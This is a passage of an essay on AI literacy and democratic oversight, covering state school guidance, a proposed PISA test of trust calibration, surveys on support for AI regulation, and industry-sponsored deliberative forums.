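States have more influence over what schools teach. Gecker and Bynum report that 37 of them had published official AI guidance for schools by August 2026. Utah requires its school districts to have AI policies by July 2027, and its state specialist trained over 7,000 teachers in a year, almost a third of the state's teachers. A new Maryland law brings AI literacy into public school teaching, according to *Maryland Moves To Make AI Literacy A Requirement For Public School Students* (Michelle, 2026). Florida has instead regulated access by requiring parents to opt in before pupils use AI teaching tools directly, as Saunders (2026) reports in *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*.

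Utah's figures measure how many teachers attended training, not whether they or their pupils became better at judging AI output. Other governments also count participants. Britain aims to train 10 million workers by 2030 and gives a digital badge to those who complete its courses, and Beijing enrolled about 1.8 million pupils in compulsory AI lessons, according to Velasco and colleagues.

The table shows what each programme tests.

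| Programme | Knowledge or skill | Self-reports | Reliance on AI outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Training required, but no set test | Not required | No set test |
| OECD and Commission framework | No test | No | Describes the skill but does not test it |
| PISA 2029, first draft | Yes | Yes, including attitudes to AI | Possibly, in simulated tasks |
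| US Department of Labor framework | No test | No | No |
| US state guidance | No common test | No common survey | No common test |

### A test item for calibration

PISA's simulated browser could support a direct test of calibration. Suppose pupils plan a class trip to an invented town with the help of a chatbot, and ask it when the last bus back leaves on Sunday. The chatbot gives a random half of them the right time, 18:40, and the rest the weekday time, 19:10, in equally confident wording. Pupils can check the bus company's timetable in the browser. Each pupil decides whether to use the chatbot's time, correct it or leave it out, and then rates how sure they are of that decision.

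Nobody can know the answer beforehand because the town is invented. Chance determines which pupils see the error, so right and wrong answers come from equally difficult questions. The full task would include several such questions, and pupils would have to choose which answers to check because they wouldn't have time to check them all. Their ratings would also show how well they judge their own performance.

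Examiners would then need to report how many right answers pupils used as well as how many wrong ones. Two hypothetical countries show why:

| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers used | 80% | 60% |
| Wrong answers used | 50% | 28% |
| d′ | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| c | −0.42 | +0.16 |

If the test contained only wrong answers, pupils in Country Y would make good decisions 72% of the time, compared with 50% in Country X. If three-quarters of the answers were right, Country X would lead by 72.5% to 63%. Yet pupils in both countries are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The scores differ only because pupils in Country X accept answers more readily.

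Each pupil would need to judge only a few answers, because PISA compares countries rather than individuals. If 2,000 pupils in a country each judged two right and two wrong answers, the margin of error for each percentage would be about 1.5 points, or somewhat higher because pupils at the same school tend to answer alike. Examiners could repeat the task with a second chatbot that pupils had seen make many mistakes in practice questions. Pupils with calibrated trust would check more of its answers and use fewer unchecked.

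## Would a more AI-literate public oversee AI better?

A pupil who checks a chatbot's bus times against the timetable can protect herself from a wrong answer, but she can't learn from it whether the company tested the chatbot properly or whether anyone would make the company fix it. Democratic oversight is meant to deal with those problems by having citizens and their representatives set limits on AI and hold its makers and users to account.

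Oversight depends more on whether people trust the firms that make AI and the agencies that regulate it than on whether they trust AI outputs. People can have one kind of trust without the other. Someone may find a chatbot accurate but think its maker is dishonest, or expect a hiring tool to make mistakes but trust a regulator to catch them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, therefore treats trust in AI technologies separately from trust in the government and AI companies to control them.

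Trust in an institution, like trust in a chatbot, can be too high or too low. People who trust a careless company too much will not demand an inspection, and people who distrust every regulator will ignore a sound warning. Trust in institutions is much harder to calibrate because few people can find out whether a company hid a bad test result, whereas a user can look up a date that a chatbot gives.

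### Concern is already widespread

In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

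Americans therefore don't need lessons to make them worry about AI, but they are much less sure whom to trust with it. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI.

More Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) thought AI was developing too fast. Similar shares of both wanted the government to prioritise human control, workers' jobs and innovation, but they disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries. These figures don't show whether the parties are further apart among people who know more about AI, as the first earlier prediction suggests.

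### What knowledge might change

Citizens who know little about AI can't follow much of the debate about it. At the start of a forum that Meta and Stanford University held in 2023, between 25% and 40% of participants, depending on the country, knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (state something false as if it were true). Between 13% and 28% knew what kind of data language models learn from. People who don't know this will struggle to follow an argument about whether companies may train models on private messages. If a company announces that its new model "no longer hallucinates", a better-informed citizen can ask how often it was wrong, on what questions, and who checked.

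On the other hand, most voters have no time to study AI policy, and they take cues from parties, newspapers and organisations they trust. A nurse who adopts her union's view of hospital AI, for example, may benefit from the work of someone who has read the contracts. But a cue can also replace thought about the policy itself. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) quotes the Trump administration's attack on "woke" AI laws in Democratic states, including Colorado's. A Republican who hears this can learn his party's position without learning anything about the law. The quote shows that politicians give such cues, but it isn't evidence that voters follow them.

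Knowledge also can't remove conflicts of interest. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota who imagines self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night and fears for his job. Learning how such trucks work might not reassure him, because the better they drive, the more likely he is to lose his job.

### Do people who know more want more regulation?

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation and took a three-question test of their knowledge of AI. They had to identify face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company, and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) as something people fear from AI. About 23% got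 all three right.

The table gives differences in support for regulation on a seven-point scale, after adjusting for the other factors and for country, age and income.

| Comparison | Difference in support |
|---|---|
| All three questions right, compared with fewer | +0.26 |
| Sees AI as a risk, compared with an opportunity | +0.63 |
| High education, compared with low | +0.66 |
| High trust in technology firms, compared with low | +0.13 (could be chance) |
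| High trust in government, compared with low | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| Left-wing, compared with centre | +0.09 (could be chance) |
| Right-wing, compared with centre | −0.04 (could be chance) |

People who knew more about AI were somewhat more supportive of regulation. The odds that they agreed at all that AI requires regulation were about 67% higher, so if 75% of less knowledgeable people agreed, about 83% of more knowledgeable people would. Seeing AI as a risk made more than twice as much difference as knowledge did.

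The true link with knowledge may be weaker than 0.26. One of the three questions tests whether people have heard of a danger of AI, so a high score partly reflects exposure to warnings. Careless answers could also create a link, as in the earlier surveys, because someone who clicks at random will average 4 on the support scale, below the average for people who read the question. Lundgren and Tallberg kept inattentive people in their main analyses but report that the results hold without them.

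Tully and colleagues found that people who scored higher on AI tests were less afraid of AI's effects on humanity, so adjusting for perceived risk may also hide part of the effect of knowledge.

Lundgren and Tallberg also tested what kind of regulation people want. Each person compared pairs of invented proposals that differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose a proposal about 12.5 percentage points more often when it aimed at safety rather than innovation. They preferred rules written by governments to rules written by firms, but by only about 3 points.

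People with high and low scores had similar preferences for safety over innovation. They differed more over who should write the rules, and high scorers more strongly preferred governments to firms. The comparison was exploratory, and social class rather than knowledge may explain this difference, since people with more education, higher incomes and professional jobs also leaned more towards government.

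The preference for government also varied by country. It appeared in China, Germany, Britain and the United States, but not in India or South Africa, and Brazilians slightly preferred firms. Lundgren and Tallberg think people may favour firms where the state is less able to govern complex technology. If so, a Brazilian who prefers firms may understand AI as well as a German does but expect less of her government.

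The two surveys asked different questions, which may be why one found no link with ideology and the other found a 22-point gap between American parties. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology by views on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, and asked whether AI needs regulation at all. Nine months later, AP-NORC asked Americans about the pace of AI, under a Republican president who opposed slowing it down. Republicans may have adopted his view, or they may have had other reasons to be less worried.

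### What people learn affects which way they move

Teaching people about AI doesn't reliably make them want more limits on it. According to *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), people tend to support regulation more after they learn about specific risks, such as discrimination in automated decisions. Their support also depends on how the regulation is framed, how much they trust institutions and what they already believe.

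In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024), participants learned about three uses of AI by public authorities: deciding where refugees should live, helping people on welfare into work, and deciding on parole. Afterwards they were more supportive of using AI in these decisions. The experiment had a comparison group, so it is better evidence than a correlation.

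These results are compatible, because a person can want the state to use AI in parole decisions and also want strict rules for it. But they show that the choice of course material matters. A course on discrimination in automated decisions and a course on using AI to help refugees could both be accurate and still move opinions in different directions. A government that wants a course to support oversight rather than one side of a dispute has to include both kinds of material.

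### A weekend of study and discussion

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if people had time to study an issue. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the method, organisers survey a representative sample, give people balanced material, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

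Meta and Stanford used this method in an October 2023 forum on how chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 1,545 participants in four countries and a comparison group of 1,108 people who only answered the surveys. Participants spent a weekend discussing proposals on issues such as whether a chatbot may remember past conversations or seem human, and answered five factual questions before and after.

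| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 |
| Knew what hallucinations are, before | 25.3% | 39.5% | 29.1% | 34.0% |
| Knew what hallucinations are, after | 32.7% | 60.0% | 45.5% | 49.6% |
| Average gain over all five questions | 3.7 points | 11.4 points | 9.5 points | 9.5 points |
| Thought AI has a positive impact, before | 77.6% | 56.4% | 65.8% | 49.8% |
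| Thought AI has a positive impact, after | 81.7% | 61.0% | 74.6% | 54.4% |
| Proposals (of 36) on which opinion clearly changed compared with the comparison group | 7 | 8 | 11 | 4 |

The gains in knowledge were modest, considering that the briefing material contained all the answers. Even afterwards, only 24% of the Americans knew what kind of data language models learn from. Some of the gain may have come from answering the same questions twice.

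Participants became more favourable to AI while learning about its faults. In Spain and the United States, for example, the share who agreed that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data rose by over 11 percentage points. The share who had tried a chatbot also rose by 7 to 12 points in each country by the end, so using one may explain some of their more favourable views.

Opinion clearly changed on 30 of 144 ratings across the four countries, compared with about seven expected by chance. The most informative changes concerned chatbots that use a person's past conversations. Relative to the comparison group, Brazilians lowered their rating of doing this without telling the user by 1.1 points, and Americans by 0.6. The average rating had been between 5 and 6. But support for doing it when users know and can see and delete their history rose by 0.6 points in Brazil and 0.5 in the United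 States. Participants made their support depend more on safeguards, rather than simply becoming more trusting or more suspicious.

Participants also differed from the comparison group in commitment. Only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the comparison group answered the second survey. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots are probably more interested in the subject than most. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by age, gender and education, but that can't correct for differences in enthusiasm.

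### Information or discussion?

Participants read briefings, heard experts and talked to each other, while the comparison group did none of these. The forum therefore can't show whether people changed their minds because of what they learned or whom they talked to. Knowledge gains don't seem to explain the changes well. Brazilians learned the least but clearly changed their opinions on seven proposals, while Americans learned more than twice as much and changed on four. With only four countries, though, this could easily be a coincidence.

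A South Korean poll in 2017 used a better design for this purpose. Citizens had to advise whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes how organisers surveyed them before they received any information, again after presentations and study materials, and a third time after a three-day session of deliberation. Any change between the first two surveys therefore could not have come from that session. The same study had AI agents play the citizens, but they reproduced neither the real panel's starting opinions nor its later changes. Researchers who want to separate the effects of information and discussion on views of AI will therefore probably need real people.

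If people changed their minds mainly because of the information they received, lessons and good journalism could have a similar effect on millions of others. If they changed their minds because they had to justify their views to strangers who disagreed, a video course would achieve little, and schools would do better to hold debates.

Discussion seems to move some opinions more than others. According to *DeliberationBench*, deliberative polls can make people less polarised about complex policies, but less so on issues that have become symbols of group identity. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports on a workshop run with vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project, where participants discussed five statements about AI that had divided people online. Only 30% changed their view on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry, and the researchers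 concluded that opinions on that statement were more entrenched. People's views on it depend partly on how much they think the state should interfere in business, which facts about AI can't settle.

### Does teaching users let companies off?

Some critics worry that AI literacy programmes shift responsibility from the makers of AI to its users. If a company's chatbot misleads people, the company can reply that they should have learned to check. This could be unfair to victims of fraud. Participants in a workshop described in Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) concluded that knowing about fraud no longer protects people from criminals who can copy a relative's voice. A grandmother who has taken a course on voice cloning may still mistake a cloned voice for her grandson's and send money. Banks, phone companies and the makers of voice-cloning software can do far more to prevent this than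 she can.

Training and legal duties are compatible, however. Factories teach workers to use a saw safely and must also fit it with a guard. The literacy duty in the EU's AI Act falls on the organisations that provide and use AI, not on individual workers. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who scored higher supported regulation more, so there is no sign that knowledge makes people content to look after themselves.

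The objection is right that fixing AI systems should take priority over teaching people about their faults. In the photo experiments by Li and colleagues, correcting an AI's confidence scores helped people more than teaching them that the scores were wrong. When a company can fix a fault once for everyone, a regulator has little reason to accept a training course for millions of users instead.

### When the seller is also the teacher

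Companies that sell AI also pay for some of the research and education about it. OpenAI worked on the trial of ChatGPT and reasoning lessons at Bocconi University, and Meta has sponsored a series of forums with Stanford. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* describes one of these forums, in which 550 people in the United States and India discussed devices such as AI glasses. In November 2025, a forum with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash brought together another 503 people from the two countries to discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users.

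This arrangement has some advantages. Companies know things about their products that outsiders don't, and they can change the products in response. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the organisers also had academics and civil society groups check the briefing material on agents for accuracy and balance. Participants in the 2023 forum did learn about hallucinations and bias, which reflect badly on the industry.

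But a course can be accurate and balanced on every subject it covers and still leave out awkward ones. The 2023 forum asked participants how chatbots should behave, a question about product design, but not whether the state should be able to inspect Meta's models or fine the company. When the same laboratory held a poll in October 2025 without a company as co-organiser, it chose a state law as the subject. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed consumers' rights and the legal duties of those who build and use AI that makes decisions about people.

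Companies and teachers can also have different aims for AI education. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) concludes that discussions underlined the importance of "transparency and education to foster greater public understanding and trust". A company has a commercial reason to treat more trust as a success. A teacher who wants calibrated trust has to accept that some pupils will finish a course trusting a product less because they had trusted it too much.

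Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues that as AI companies grow more powerful, democratic input becomes more essential for holding them accountable. Input alone can't hold them accountable, because a company can ignore advice. The forums also don't show how much the sponsor matters, since nobody compared a company's briefing with an independent one. A simple precaution would be to let companies explain their products but have schools or public bodies decide what a course covers and how to judge it. *Who gets to decide what AI literacy means?* (Potarazu and Knoop, 2026) quotes professor Sam Illingworth's definition, which few AI sellers would choose: "knowing when to use AI and when to leave it alone."

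### Distrust as a civic skill

Some distrust of powerful institutions is useful to a democracy. The Cumbrian sheep farmers Wynne interviewed had good reasons to doubt official accounts of the fallout, and they were partly right. If citizens believed everything AI companies said about safety, politicians would have little reason to ask for proof. On this view, AI literacy should make people harder to reassure.

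The argument is sound as long as distrust responds to evidence. For example, a citizen may ask whether an outside laboratory confirmed the results in a company's safety report, and believe the report if it did. A citizen who dismisses every such report is like user B in the earlier example, who became more sceptical without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Companies also gain nothing from being honest if the public disbelieves them either way.

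General distrust can also weaken oversight, because people who distrust companies and governments equally have no one they trust to inspect AI systems. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who trusted their government more, or technology firms less, preferred government rules more strongly. Distrust of firms therefore seems more likely to lead to support for public oversight when people still have some confidence in the state. The 39% of Americans who trust neither political party on AI may be right to distrust both, but it is harder for them to act on their concern by voting.

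Some evidence suggests that ordinary people can distrust AI selectively. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that participants in the forum on agents were cautious about letting AI handle medical or financial tasks, but were more open to it with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services* found something similar in Norway, where people's positive views of AI in a welfare case rested partly on trust in government and partly on confidence in human oversight and transparent processes.

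These answers are about safeguards that work as described, but in practice a user who presses "delete my history" can't see whether the company has deleted it.

### What citizens need besides knowledge

Suppose a welfare agency uses AI to decide 10,000 claims, half from people under 50 and half from people over 50. The system wrongly refuses 100 of the younger claimants (2%) and 200 of the older ones (4%). Each claimant sees only the letter about their own claim, so even a machine learning expert over 50 could not tell from her refusal that the system makes twice as many errors with people her age.

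Incident reports could reveal the problem. If half of the people who were wrongly refused complained, and the agency published the successful complaints, the public would see 50 from younger people and 100 from older people. But complaint counts can mislead, because one group may be more willing to complain or know more about how to do it.

An independent test would be more reliable. If an auditor picked 1,000 claims at random from each group and decided them again by hand, the audit would have roughly a 75% chance of showing a statistically clear difference. With 500 from each group, the chance would be a little under half. The auditor would need legal access to the records and the money to check 2,000 claims. An AI-literate public could demand this access and funding, but its literacy could not replace them.

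People also need rights they can use in their own case. Colorado's law covers AI that helps make decisions about things like jobs, housing and health care. Rodriguez, one of the lawmakers discussing how to implement it in March 2026, told Birkeland (2026) that his priority was for consumers to know they had access to the decision and "an opportunity to correct". If an AI tool rejected a woman's application for a flat, such a right could let her find out that it had used someone else's debt record. She would need to know her own finances, but not how the tool worked.

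Finally, somebody needs the power to act on what complaints and audits reveal. If the welfare agency can ignore the auditor, older claimants will go on losing money they are owed. A regulator or court that can suspend the system and order repayment gives the agency a reason to fix it. Voters can then judge the regulator by whether it acted, which is easier for most people than judging the AI. Lessons on AI could teach pupils who regulates it, where to complain and what the regulator can order.
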